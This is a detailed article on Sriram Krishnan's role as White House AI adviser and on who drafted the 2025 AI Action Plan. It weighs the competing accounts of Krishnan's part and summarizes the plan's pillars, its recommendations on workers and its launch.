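# Sriram Krishnan and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan

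## Krishnan, his White House post and the order that called for a plan

Sriram Krishnan is an Indian-born American technology executive and former venture capitalist who served as the White House's senior policy adviser on artificial intelligence (AI) from January 2025 to the end of June 2026. He worked mostly alongside David Sacks, an investor and President Donald Trump's "AI and crypto czar". Krishnan is best known in government for the AI Action Plan, a White House strategy released on July 23, 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies. The plan was meant to speed up data center construction, keep American AI companies ahead of their rivals and get other countries to use American rather than Chinese technology.

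Accounts of Krishnan's part in the AI Action Plan differ. On the day the White House released the plan, Sharon Goldman (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that Sacks and Krishnan had produced it over the previous six months. Krishnan's farewell post of June 2026, which appears in the Times of Oman's *White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan to step down end of June* (2026), lists "architecting and publishing" the plan first among his accomplishments. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical watchdog profile, says only that he was involved in the drafting. But the published plan carries other officials' names, and another official drafted most of it. Because "architecting" is a vague word, this section starts with the job Krishnan held and whom Trump told to write a plan.

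### From Microsoft to the White House

Krishnan moved to the United States in 2007 to work at Microsoft, on an L-1 visa, which lets companies transfer staff between countries. According to Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024), he stayed just over six years, mostly working on the cloud-computing service Azure, and then held senior product jobs at Snap, Facebook, Yahoo and Twitter. He became a US citizen in 2016. The Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Sriram Krishnan*, credits him with helping to shape Facebook's advertising network for outside apps and Twitter's home timeline. His career in these years included no government work.

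He became a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, in late 2020 (according to Axios) or 2021 (according to the Milken Institute). The firm helped finance Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022, and Krishnan represented it there, spending time in what Axios calls the "war room" with friends of Musk, including Sacks. In 2023 Krishnan moved to London to open the firm's first office outside the United States, which focused on young cryptocurrency companies. He announced in November 2024 that he would leave at the end of the year. According to Axios, this was before Trump offered either him or Sacks a job. The Revolving Door Project notes that the London office closed soon afterwards. Many people in the industry knew Krishnan better as a talk show host. During the pandemic, he and his wife, the entrepreneur Aarthi Ramamurthy, started a show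 on the audio app Clubhouse. The show, whose guests included Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, later became a podcast.

Trump announced the appointment on December 22, 2024. Krishnan later said that Sacks had recruited him. The reaction on the right was fierce and had little to do with AI. Krishnan had argued for raising the caps on how many green cards, or permanent-residence permits, can go to people from any one country each year. So many skilled workers from India apply that they can wait decades under these caps. Laura Loomer, a far-right commentator loyal to Trump, called the appointment "deeply disturbing" and said she had voted for fewer H-1B visas, the temporary permits many technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. Much of the rest of the hostility was openly racist.

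It is doubtful that Krishnan had ever backed more H-1B visas. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported in its science-policy newsletter that he supported greatly expanding access to them. A few days later, after looking at the claims on social media, Axios found that he had not specifically commented on H-1B visas. Axios's account seems safer because it addresses the claim directly, and AIP cited no statement by Krishnan.

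Sacks replied to the critics that Krishnan was advising on AI and would have "no influence over US immigration policy", a defense that the Indian-American magazine American Kahani's *Sriram Krishnan Departs the White House* (2026) quotes at length. That was a fair description of the job, though Axios pointed out that the two subjects could overlap because AI companies want to hire many skilled workers. A post by the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy about mediocrity in American culture soon became a bigger target. Krishnan was still associated with the dispute over skilled immigration a year and a half later, when The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* mentioned it in the subheading.

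### An adviser among offices with more power

Trump placed the job in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and a staff list is consistent with that. Each year the White House has to tell Congress who works in the White House Office, which houses the president's closest aides. The list that the White House (2025) sent for July 1, 2025 includes Sacks, at a salary of zero, but neither Krishnan nor Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP. OSTP is a separate unit with its own staff, so both absences are to be expected, though they don't prove where Krishnan worked.

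The job was to advise. In Trump's words, Krishnan was to "help shape and coordinate AI policy across government", and to work closely with Sacks. A policy adviser at OSTP cannot issue a regulation, grant a license or give an agency an order. To get anything done, Krishnan needed the agreement of people in four other positions of influence, or at least their indifference:

- OSTP itself, under Kratsios, advises the president on science and technology and coordinates the agencies' work in those fields.
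- The AI and crypto czar had the task of guiding the administration's policy on both subjects, although this too was an advisory post, which, as AIP noted, needed no confirmation by the Senate.
- The National Security Council, whose staff work under the president's national security adviser, coordinates foreign, defense and intelligence policy.
- The Commerce Department administers most controls on the export of advanced technology and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

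Of these, only Commerce has its own regulatory power over companies. The difference was clear in June 2026, when the administration put export controls on the AI company Anthropic. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The same article calls Sacks and Krishnan key architects of the administration's AI agenda. An adviser the president listens to may matter much more than his title suggests, but that kind of influence leaves few documents and is easy to exaggerate afterwards.

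American Kahani, citing a site called All Toc, reports that Krishnan moved in early 2026 to the National Economic Council, the White House body that coordinates economic policy. Better-placed sources do not support this. When Axios described the council's role in AI policy that June, it named Ryan Baasch, a council aide who had worked alongside Sacks and Krishnan, but did not identify Krishnan as council staff. Krishnan's farewell post mentions only "my role at the White House".

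Two small signs suggest that he may have moved to the council. An earlier Milken Institute biography puts his post at OSTP, while the later one lists only "The White House". In the list of helpers in his farewell, the first colleague he thanked by name was Kevin Hassett, the council's director, followed by Kratsios. He may have come to work more closely with Hassett's staff, but this doesn't show that he held a job there, and the move remains unconfirmed.

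### Clearing away the Biden order

The plan began with an executive order, a signed instruction from the president to federal agencies. Such an order cannot make or repeal a statute. The policy Trump wanted to undo rested largely on Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden had signed on October 30, 2023. AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* describes Biden's order as a broad set of safety, security and civil rights requirements.

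The most contested part of Biden's order concerned the largest models. Using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, Biden required companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than the models of the day had used. Companies had to describe the training, explain how they protected the model from theft and hand over the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to release anything. Other parts of the order dealt with discrimination, workers, privacy and the government's own use of AI.

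Krishnan has described the Biden approach differently. In a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Law Disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, he said that it "purely focused on existential risks" and kept American technology from allies, and he recalled Trump rescinding an executive order that had restricted allies' access. The claim about existential risks is hard to reconcile with the breadth of order 14110. He also confused that order, which set no limits on selling chips to allied countries, with a separate Commerce Department rule that did, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. This is a loose recollection rather than a serious distortion, but it is a reason for caution where Krishnan is the only source.

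Trump revoked Biden's order 14110 on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which rescinded a long list of Biden's actions. Many accounts, including those in the trade magazine Government Technology and the AI Law Wiki, attribute the revocation to order 14179, which followed three days later. The administration's letter to Congress, printed as *House Document 119-28* (2025), confirms that it was 14148, and order 14179 itself describes Biden's order as already "revoked".

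In order 14179, Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). He also called for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" but did not define either phrase.

Revoking an order does not by itself cancel the rules and guidance that agencies have written under it, so Trump told three officials to review everything agencies had done under order 14110 and identify whatever stood in the way of the new policy. The agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind those measures, so far as the law allowed, and to grant exemptions where that took time. Trump also gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI.

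The order left the new AI policy to a later document. In section 4, Trump gave his officials 180 days to write this "action plan" and submit it to him, which made it due on July 22, 2025. The plan came out the next day.

### The officials whom Trump charged with the plan

The same three officials were responsible for developing the plan: the assistant to the president for science and technology, a post Kratsios came to hold; the special adviser for AI and crypto, Sacks; and the national security adviser. Michael Waltz was national security adviser when Trump signed the order, but by the time the plan appeared, Marco Rubio held the post while also serving as secretary of state.

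These three were to coordinate with the president's assistants for economic and domestic policy, the director of the budget office, and the heads of any other agencies that the science adviser and the national security adviser thought relevant. The order gave Sacks no formal say in choosing those agencies. It also did not guarantee the Commerce Department a role, despite the department's power over exports.

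The order does not mention Krishnan's post. But presidents address orders to senior officials, whose staff then do much of the work. Krishnan had a place in the office of one of the three officials and worked closely with another. He could easily have shaped the plan, though the order shows that Trump did not formally make him responsible for it. Sacks stood beside the president at the signing. According to The Information, Trump asked him whether the order would take the country to the forefront, and Sacks answered, "Absolutely."

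On the podcast Law Disrupted, Krishnan recalled that the White House called him in a few hours before he took the oath of office. People there, "including the President", wanted to know why a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was doing so well, and whether the company had really built it so cheaply. He was not yet a government employee, he said, so he had to go in on a guest pass to brief everybody.

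The only account of the briefing is Krishnan's, which he gave a year and a half later to a friendly host. The outline is plausible, because a president would want somebody to explain the market's reaction to DeepSeek. The company released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and on January 27 alarm over it cut the value of American technology companies by hundreds of billions of dollars.

It is unclear when Krishnan joined the government. American Kahani dates his start to January 20, which would put the briefing on the day of R1's release, before most people in Washington had heard of it. Krishnan also said on the podcast that he went to the Paris AI summit, held on February 10 and 11, in his first two weeks. His recollections suggest that he started in the last days of January. If so, Trump signed order 14179, which set the deadline and named the three responsible officials, several days before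 Krishnan joined the staff. Krishnan recalled on the podcast that Trump "gave us four to five months" to come up with the plan, but the order allowed about six.

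## Who wrote the AI Action Plan

Dean Ball, a policy adviser who worked at OSTP from April to August 2025, drafted most of the AI Action Plan. The published plan names three higher-ranking officials as its authors, and Krishnan's biographies call him a key architect of it. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because "author" can mean either the official responsible for a document or the person who wrote the text, and "architect" does not specify what someone contributed.

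Within about a month of leaving the government, Ball gave two long interviews about the drafting of the plan and explained in some detail how he had done the work. Kratsios answered questions about the plan in public a week after it came out. Krishnan has said much less about how it was written, so most of the evidence for his part comes from biographies and press reports.

### From the request for comments to a first draft

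The decision to write a list of actions came before Trump's order. During the presidential transition, the people preparing the order debated whether to produce another national AI strategy and settled on actions that agencies could start quickly, according to the transcript of a talk at a Washington think tank, CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). Kratsios did not say who took part. Krishnan may have, since Trump had announced his appointment in December.

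OSTP and the National Science Foundation then issued a request for information, a formal notice inviting the public to comment in writing on what the plan should contain. They received more than 10,000 replies, though Kratsios had wondered whether anyone would notice the request, since few people have heard of his office. Respondents included AI and financial companies, civil society groups, Hollywood actors, former politicians and groups representing dairy farmers. The online journal Just Security published an article on the responses on March 18, 2025, so at least some were public about a month before Ball started work.

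Ball read many of the comments after he arrived. In a September 2025 interview with Statecraft, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said a small number were extremely useful, including specific suggestions about supplying data centers with power, a subject he needed to learn. He had also wanted a section on agriculture but left it out because he did not find enough proposals he felt sure of.

The comments make it harder to trace ideas to any one adviser. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, wrote that the plan adopted many of the respondents' proposals, including support for open models, faster permits, limits on state regulation and research into how AI models work. Krishnan favored several of these policies, but large companies with lobbyists in Washington had also supported them in writing.

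CSET considered immigration the plan's most notable omission. Google and many other respondents had stressed that the United States needs foreign talent to stay ahead in AI, and Krishnan was best known for supporting skilled immigration when he entered government. But the omission is weak evidence about his influence, because Sacks had promised that Krishnan would have no say on immigration, and the subject divided Trump's supporters so badly that any drafter had reason to avoid it.

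Ball did not join OSTP until mid-April, as Grace Dille reported for the trade publication MeriTalk, and by then almost half of the 180 days had passed. He had published a list of policy proposals shortly after the November 2024 election, which caught the attention of people joining the new administration, and he talked with Kratsios about a job before the inauguration. In an August 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he said that getting the offer was the easy part. Finding a way to employ him then took several months, because Congress keeps OSTP's budget small and many of the office's staff formally belong to other agencies, universities or nonprofits.

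Ball told Statecraft that by late April the draft was already about 75% similar to the published text. If that date and his start date are both right, most of the plan existed within two or three weeks of his first day. He attributes this speed to having done most of his research before he joined. He advises anyone taking a policy job in government to arrive with nearly finished ideas, because there will be no time to develop them there.

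That still leaves a gap of nearly twelve weeks, from January 23 to the middle of April. Ball said he personally held the pen for "the vast majority" of the process, which implies that somebody else held it at the start. OSTP staff may have written an outline in those weeks, sorted the comments, or done little while they waited for him. Krishnan was in the government for almost all of that time. If he shaped the plan's priorities before there was a text, he most likely did so then, though he did not say so when he talked about the plan on Law Disrupted.

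The target date may also have moved. Kratsios said at CSIS that Trump had issued an order on AI education while officials were still writing a national strategy "that was coming out in June". He may have misspoken. But if the White House first aimed for June, that would help explain why Krishnan recalled Trump giving them four to five months, when the order calling for the plan allowed 180 days.

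### What it means to hold the pen

In Washington, the person who "holds the pen" controls the master copy of a document and decides what to do with other officials' comments. Many comments improve the draft, but sometimes one agency wants a change that another opposes. Ball explained that the person holding the pen then chooses the wording.

This gave him a lot of influence for someone in an office with so little formal power. The Statecraft interviewer compared it with "Own the paper," a principle from the Obama administration's OSTP that whoever keeps a project's documents is in charge of the project. A drafter's wording also stays in unless a critic notices it, objects to it and persuades people to change it.

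Ball's influence on the plan had limits. He checked with his superiors before deciding how to run the review. He has since argued that there is a good case for a single worldwide licensing rule for AI chip exports, but he left it out of the plan because the Commerce Department writes its own export rules. He was also unsure whether building location tracking into chips was technically feasible, so the plan only recommends exploring the idea.

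In late May, halfway through the drafting, Rubio reorganized the National Security Council, and much of its technology work passed to OSTP. "Anything vaguely AI-related was transferred by default to me," Ball said. For example, he might receive a half-written executive order, send it to the agencies that would have to carry it out and settle its contents.

Krishnan and Ball had nearly identical titles as senior policy advisers on AI, and apparently worked in the same office. But Ball says he was the one who received the drafts and managed the reviews, so their jobs seem to have been quite different.

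### Twenty to forty reviews at once

White House staff who want a new policy normally consult every agency with a stake in it. The agencies discuss the idea, comment on successive drafts and eventually approve it, a step called "clearance". Ball thought this would be a bad way to review the plan. It covered so much that nearly the whole government had a stake in some part of it, and he did not want everybody commenting on everything. He expected delays and unhelpful remarks from officials he did not know.

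He also worried about leaks. He explained on The Cognitive Revolution that officials often leak a draft to kill an idea, because senior people read about it in the newspaper, get angry and drop it. He gave a similar reason for not publishing a draft for comment, saying that companies would have panicked over half-formed proposals while the White House was in the middle of trade negotiations and talks with Congress.

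So Ball divided the plan by objective. By CSET's count it has 30, each with a short explanation and a list of recommended actions. Ball worked out which agencies each objective concerned, including some that the text did not name, and sent each agency only the explanations and lists for its own objectives. If the Energy Department appeared in one of an objective's five recommended actions, it would get all five, so that its staff could see what other agencies were meant to do. The Commerce Department, which comes up throughout, saw nearly the whole plan.

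Ball estimated that 20, or perhaps 40, reviews ran in parallel over about two and a half months. He spent part of that time on wording and part winning over the agencies' leaders, sometimes by visiting them, so that the White House's wishes wouldn't surprise them. He also used AI models to simulate an agency's objections before he sent out a passage, so that he could revise it or at least have an answer ready.

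White House offices received the full plan about a month before its release and could comment on all of it. The agencies got the complete text only at the last minute, and even then Ball asked them to approve only their own passages. The White House released the plan on July 23.

On release day, Ball wrote in *America's AI Action Plan*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that people in Washington were wrong to malign interagency review and that the plan would have been "far weaker" without it. A few weeks later he told The Cognitive Revolution that a lot of good ideas would probably have died if everyone had commented on everything. The two views are consistent because Ball himself had narrowed the review he praised.

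This method let very few people make decisions about the plan as a whole. An Energy Department official could improve a recommendation on the power grid, but could hardly argue that it mattered more than something in another department's section, which he had not seen. People in the White House could make that argument, so Krishnan had opportunities that hardly any agency official had, first in OSTP while Ball was writing and again when the full text circulated in early summer. There is no record of what he did with them.

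### Why the plan has no "shalls"

Ball could run such an informal review because the plan does not order anybody to do anything. He called it a "should" type of document, with no "shalls". In executive orders, presidents use "shall" to command federal employees. Trump did not sign the plan, but the executive orders he signed alongside it were binding, so they went through the ordinary review.

The weaker verb presumably made approval easier, because an agency can accept a recommendation and still delay acting on it. Ball tried to compensate by choosing actions that agencies could take with their existing money and legal powers. He had expected critics to attack the plan harshly, and he thought its good reception helped a great deal because it made agencies want to be part of the plan.

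The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan and describes a "litany" of requests for information, model evaluations, new standards and other measures over the plan's first year.

Someone in the White House has to keep pressing agencies to act. Ball said that agencies carry out the parts of executive orders that have deadlines, and that a visit from the president can serve the same purpose. If an agency stalls, staff first try to resolve the problem with it directly. If that fails, it takes a call to the president's chief of staff. Ball considered this the hard part of the work and did not think he was especially good at it. That was one of his reasons for leaving in August, along with the coming birth of his first child.

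Krishnan stayed for more than ten months after that. Some of the credit he gets for the plan may be for his work in this later period, when the text was already finished and the job was to get people to act on it.

### Who gets the credit

The AI Action Plan lists Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio as its authors. Ball named the same three in his post on release day and did not list himself. Trump had made the holders of their posts responsible for the plan in Executive Order 14179, so Rubio, who held two jobs, may not have written any of it. Kratsios was probably the most involved of the three, since his office led the drafting and he had recruited Ball.

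Kratsios was also well placed to know who wrote the plan. Dille reported that Kratsios publicly thanked Ball in August for his "tremendous work on the AI Action Plan". Farewell messages tend to be generous, but Kratsios was one of the plan's named authors and had no obvious reason to give the credit to a subordinate who had been there for four months.

*Dean Woodley Ball*, a speaker biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation, gives the best short description of Ball's role. It calls him the plan's "primary staff drafter", which leaves the responsibility with his superiors. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, goes a little further in *Dean Ball* and calls him the "primary author". Ball told Statecraft "I wrote the plan", but he told The Cognitive Revolution that he was "not the single author" and had exercised a lot of creative direction.

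Ball has an obvious interest in being credited with the plan. When he announced that he would join OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a policy team, *Who Is Dean Ball?*, on the Indian news site Republic World, called him the plan's "primary author and architect". He can also be careless about background. He told Statecraft that the order calling for the plan had also revoked Biden's order, which is a common mistake.

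His account of the drafting is still the most reliable. He gave a detailed account within weeks of the events, and officials across the government who had dealt with him could have contradicted it.

Goldman's statement in *Fortune* that Sacks and Krishnan "produced the report" is hard to accept as it stands. She gave no source, left out Ball, and mentioned Kratsios only as a guest at the launch, although his name is on the plan. Her article was mainly about that launch, which Sacks's podcast helped to host, and a reporter there could easily have concluded that Sacks led the work on the plan with Krishnan as his main assistant. "Produced" might also mean only that the two men oversaw the work. That would be a fair description of Sacks's role, because Trump had made him responsible for the plan, but Goldman offered no evidence that it fits Krishnan's.

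The Milken Institute's speaker biographies of Krishnan, both the earlier and the later one, describe him more vaguely as "a key architect" of the plan. Speakers or their offices usually supply such texts, so this is probably how Krishnan or the White House wanted people to see him. They were certainly in a position to know what he had done, but speaker biographies are promotional, and the phrase "a key architect" is compatible with any number of others.

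Others have repeated Krishnan's claim about his role in stronger and weaker forms. His farewell post used the word "architecting", while New India Abroad (2026) wrote "helping develop and publish". A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position*, called him a leading figure "helping craft policies" on frontier technologies. The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* credited him with "a central role" in the plan. These reporters had no inside view of the drafting, and their accounts differ mostly in paraphrase.

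The strongest claim about Krishnan's role is on the web page for the July 2026 Law Disrupted interview, where the producers write that he "largely developed" the plan. That is very hard to reconcile with Ball's account. On the recording, the host, John Quinn, said only that Krishnan was "very involved in architecting" it. Quinn is a lawyer whose firm represents Andreessen Horowitz, and he did not witness the plan's development.

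Krishnan claimed less credit for the plan than his billing gave him. He said that Trump "gave us" some months to come up with the plan and that he was "very proud of it". He did not say that he had written it or describe anyone writing it. Even "us" is imprecise, because he had just warned listeners that he still said "we" when he meant the administration. He did say that he and Sacks were "a big part" of the administration's work on AI, which is a broader claim and easier to believe.

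### Looking for Krishnan's part in the text

The origins of some features of the plan are known, and none of those features came from Krishnan. Kratsios told CSIS that the idea of selling American AI abroad as a complete package went back to his time in the first Trump administration, when he tried to talk other governments out of using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Those governments had found the Chinese offer easier to buy. Ball explained why the plan puts less weight than Biden did on building data centers on federal land. He doubted that land was what held construction back, and he disliked making the federal government a landlord. Both men gave specific accounts, though they may remember their own ideas better than other people's.

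Krishnan comes closest to describing a contribution to the plan when he discusses exports. He recalled on Law Disrupted that he spent a day at the Paris AI summit talking to ambassadors, many of them angry that the Biden administration had kept American technology from their countries. This was two months before Ball joined OSTP. Getting that technology to allies became one of the plan's main aims. Krishnan may have brought the complaint home and strengthened the case for exports, but he did not say so. He told the story to illustrate what he thought Biden had got wrong, and did not connect it to any passage in the plan.

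He also said that officials had "many conversations" behind closed doors about how to handle the risks of AI. He did not say what he had argued for or whether those conversations changed the plan's text.

Krishnan shares many of the opinions in the plan. He thinks it vital, for instance, for American companies to lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and the plan encourages companies to release them. But commenters had asked for that as well, so crediting the passage to Krishnan would take further evidence, such as an email, a marked-up draft or a colleague who remembered him pressing for it.

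His colleagues' silence is not strong evidence against him either. Ball did not name Krishnan in the Statecraft interview, and Kratsios did not name him at CSIS. But Kratsios also did not name Ball, who had done much of the work. When Ball left, he thanked Sacks and Krishnan on X, though not for anything in particular.

Ball said that below the most senior ranks of the White House, titles counted for little, and influence went to people whom others wanted in meetings because they could say something useful at short notice. Krishnan had a background in the industry and was close to Sacks, so he could have influenced the plan by changing minds in meetings, even if he never worked on the draft.

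OSTP was also small, with perhaps 25 or 30 people when Ball left. It is hard to believe that a senior AI adviser in an office that small did not discuss the administration's main AI document while a colleague was writing it. So the Revolving Door Project is very probably right to say, in its separate profile of Krishnan, that he was involved in the drafting. The group has no reason to flatter either man, and it calls only Ball the "primary author".

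On the available evidence, Krishnan was a senior adviser who very probably helped shape the plan's priorities and commented on it, while Ball wrote most of the text and ran the reviews under Kratsios. Neither the plan nor the public accounts of Ball, Kratsios and Krishnan tie a particular passage or decision to Krishnan. He can safely be called a contributor. He may have been a key architect, but that is unproven, and it is wrong to call him the plan's author.

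## What the plan says and how Krishnan presented it

The AI Action Plan has 23 pages of text, almost all of it recommendations to federal agencies. Over the following year, Krishnan promoted it on podcasts and at conferences as a plan to cut regulation, build infrastructure and get the world to use American technology. That summary is fair to the plan's direction but leaves out much of what the White House asked agencies to do, including most of the recommendations on workers, science and safety.

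### Three pillars and 103 recommendations

The plan starts with a two-page introduction in which the White House declares a race for "global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. The introduction promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance, "all at once". The rest falls under three headings, or "pillars", each divided into objectives. A count of the objectives and the bullet points under them gives these totals:

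| Pillar | Objectives | Recommended actions |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate AI innovation | 15 | 58 |
| Build American AI infrastructure | 8 | 29 |
| Lead in international AI diplomacy and security | 7 | 16 |

The total of 103 matches the Wilson Center's count. Many descriptions are less precise, such as Michele Hujber's for the innovation-policy group SSTI, which gives "over 90". One recommendation, about building tests for national security risks, appears twice in identical words, perhaps because most reviewers saw the document only in pieces.

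The innovation pillar starts with removing regulations, but it also covers open-weight models, automated laboratories, the military's use of AI and faked evidence in court. The infrastructure pillar covers data centers, the power grid, chip factories and the electricians and technicians needed to build them, as well as cybersecurity. In the international pillar, the White House wants to sell American AI to allies while keeping advanced technology from adversaries. It also recommends testing models for dangerous abilities and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

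Three principles are meant to guide the whole plan. American workers should gain from AI, AI systems should be free of ideological bias, and the government should stop people from misusing or stealing the technology while watching for unforeseen risks.

Each objective has a short explanation followed by a list of actions, most with a named lead agency. The verbs vary a good deal in strength. Officials should "explore" location checks on exported chips and "consider" a guideline for detecting deepfakes, but they should "mandate" that federal employees who could benefit from AI language models get access to them. Even the strongly worded actions are not binding. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes the document as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector.

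### One objective in detail: workers

For example, the objective "Empower American Workers in the Age of AI" opens with the explanation that AI will create new industries and change work in every occupation, so workers will need help with the transition. It then lists six recommended actions.

The first two concern training. The departments of Labor, Education and Commerce and the National Science Foundation should make AI skills a priority in the education and job-training programs they already fund. The Treasury should clarify that many AI courses may count as educational assistance under an existing section of the tax code, so that employers can reimburse workers for them tax-free.

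Two more of the plan's recommendations are meant to find out how AI is affecting jobs. One is for the government's statistical agencies to study this with data they already collect, such as a Census Bureau survey that tracks which firms use AI. The other is for the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub, which would publish regular analyses and plan for scenarios ranging from small effects on employment to large ones.

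The last two recommendations are for people who lose their jobs or might lose them. The plan says the Labor Department should pay for rapid retraining with discretionary funds, where available, and tell states how they can spend federal layoff-response funds on workers who are still employed but at risk. It should also work with the Commerce Department to test new approaches through pilot programs that states and local workforce organizations would run under two existing laws.

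All six actions rely on money, data or legal powers the agencies already had, the basis on which Ball said he chose them. This made them quick to start but limited them. The objective contains no new benefit for displaced workers and places no requirements on employers who replace staff with software.

The Department of Labor acted on part of it within weeks, issuing guidance in August 2025 that encouraged states and localities to use existing workforce funding for AI literacy. Progress on the hub has been slower, or at least less visible. In *AI Workforce Hub*, an undated page from Keith Sonderling's time as acting secretary, the department writes that the hub "will be" a research and development lab combining public and private data. The page lists the questions the lab is meant to answer, such as how demand for jobs and skills is changing.

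The objective also fits poorly with the promise in the plan's introduction that AI will complement Americans' work, not replace it. Officials would hardly have needed retraining funds for "AI-related job displacement" if they had been sure of that. The detailed part of the plan is more cautious than the introduction and seems a better guide to what officials expected.

### The launch

The White House presented the plan on July 23, 2025, at a summit called "Winning the AI Race" at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington. The hosts were the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology executives and investors together with members of Congress, and *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks presents with three other investors. Sacks was also a White House official, and the plan carried his name.

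Trump gave the keynote, his first major speech on AI since returning to office, according to the New York Stock Exchange's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), a page of video interviews recorded at the event. Technology chief executives and senior officials also appeared. Photographs in the Associated Press' *From tech podcasts to policy* (2025) show that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, was there.

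Goldman reported that the audience of several hundred rose and cheered when Vice President JD Vance came on stage. Vance said the United States had the best hardware and software but could not become complacent. "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders," he said. David Friedberg, one of the podcast's hosts, told the audience that AI was "not destroying jobs" and blamed the media for a false narrative. The plan's objective on workers is less definite about AI's effect on jobs.

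The plan came out alongside three executive orders, as AI Law Wiki notes:

- "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure"
- "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government"
- "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack"

### "The metric is market share"

Krishnan started promoting the plan the same month on *No Priors*, a podcast hosted by the investors Sarah Guo and Elad Gil for people in the AI industry. In September he spoke at two Washington conferences on consecutive days, where he defined the race with China more precisely than the plan does.

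The first was Politico's AI and technology summit on September 16. "Let's make sure the world is using the American [technology] stack," Krishnan said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). The "stack" is the layers of technology behind an AI service: chips and the data-center systems around them, the models that run on them, and the applications people use. He argued that the race would be decided by how much of the world used the American versions.

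He repeated this the next day in an interview with Dan Primack at an Axios summit. "The metric is market share," he said, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He gave both economic dominance and national security as reasons for pursuing it. Another Axios account of the event (2025) says he described the race as a "business strategy".

This definition has some support in the plan. The introduction predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. On this view, a country whose hospitals, banks and ministries run on American models and chips will find it costly to switch, and will adopt American standards along with the products. China would have the same advantages wherever its products were adopted first.

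Krishnan's definition also partly answers an objection that Axios had published a few days after the launch. *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) described a competition with "no clear prize or finish line" and argued that victories in earlier races, such as the space race, had not lasted long or meant much. His definition at least provides a measure, market share, but it doesn't provide a finish line, because a company or country can always lose market share again. The plan's own comparison with the space race fits his definition poorly, because the United States could claim to have won that race by landing on the Moon.

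Axios pointed out that market share is also hard to calculate. Chip sales are fairly easy to count in dollars or computing power, but models could be compared by users, revenue, or the amount of text they process, and each measure might give a different leader. People can run open-weight models privately, so these models may earn their developer nothing and leave little record of their use. A measure of market share could therefore miss them, though Krishnan considered American leadership in open-weight models vital.

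A bigger difficulty is that gaining market share in one layer of the stack can reduce it in another. If an American company sells advanced chips to a Chinese AI lab, the American share of the chip market goes up, but the lab may use those chips to build a model that takes customers from American models. A government that measures success by market share still has to decide which layer matters more.

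Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) infers that Krishnan's measure would prioritize American companies' global sales, including sales to China, though Krishnan did not say this himself. At the same summit, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that chips might be the only advantage the United States had over China. If he is right, the United States could lose its lead by selling chips to Chinese companies to gain market share. Krishnan saw chips mainly as a product that spreads American influence, while Amodei saw them as a scarce resource that the United States should keep from a rival.

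Krishnan later took his case to a broader audience on the *Shawn Ryan Show*, an interview podcast hosted by a former Navy SEAL. In 2026 he attended the Hill and Valley Forum, the group that had co-hosted the plan's launch. His comments afterwards were more cheerleading than argument. According to New India Abroad, he wrote on X that people there seemed "optimistic and energized" about tackling large problems together, including the AI race, AI's effect on the economy and the military's need for the best technology. He also said that the United States could control the race if government, industry and universities worked together more widely.

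When Trump went to China for a summit in May 2026, U.S. officials were still divided over what advanced technology to let China buy, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed a worldwide system for governing AI that could include China. Although companies competing for market share have few reasons to cooperate on such a system, rivals can still agree on safety rules, as aircraft makers do.

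### How his summary compares with the text

Krishnan gave his fullest account of the policy on Law Disrupted in July 2026, after he had left the White House. Law Disrupted summarizes his view as a call for lighter regulation, more computing power and infrastructure, and access to American technology for allies. These points correspond roughly to the three pillars, in order. His slogan for the policy was "let Silicon Valley cook", meaning that the government should let technology companies get on with their work.

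The slogan fits the infrastructure pillar fairly well, since the aim there is mostly to speed up construction, but it describes the innovation pillar poorly. Only five of that pillar's 58 actions come under removing red tape. Many of the others require the government to do more, not simply get out of Silicon Valley's way. The White House wants it to build scientific datasets, pay for automated laboratories, study the labor market, help universities get computing power, and train its own staff. One recommendation is to explore sequencing the genomes of living things on federal land so that scientists can train biological models on the data.

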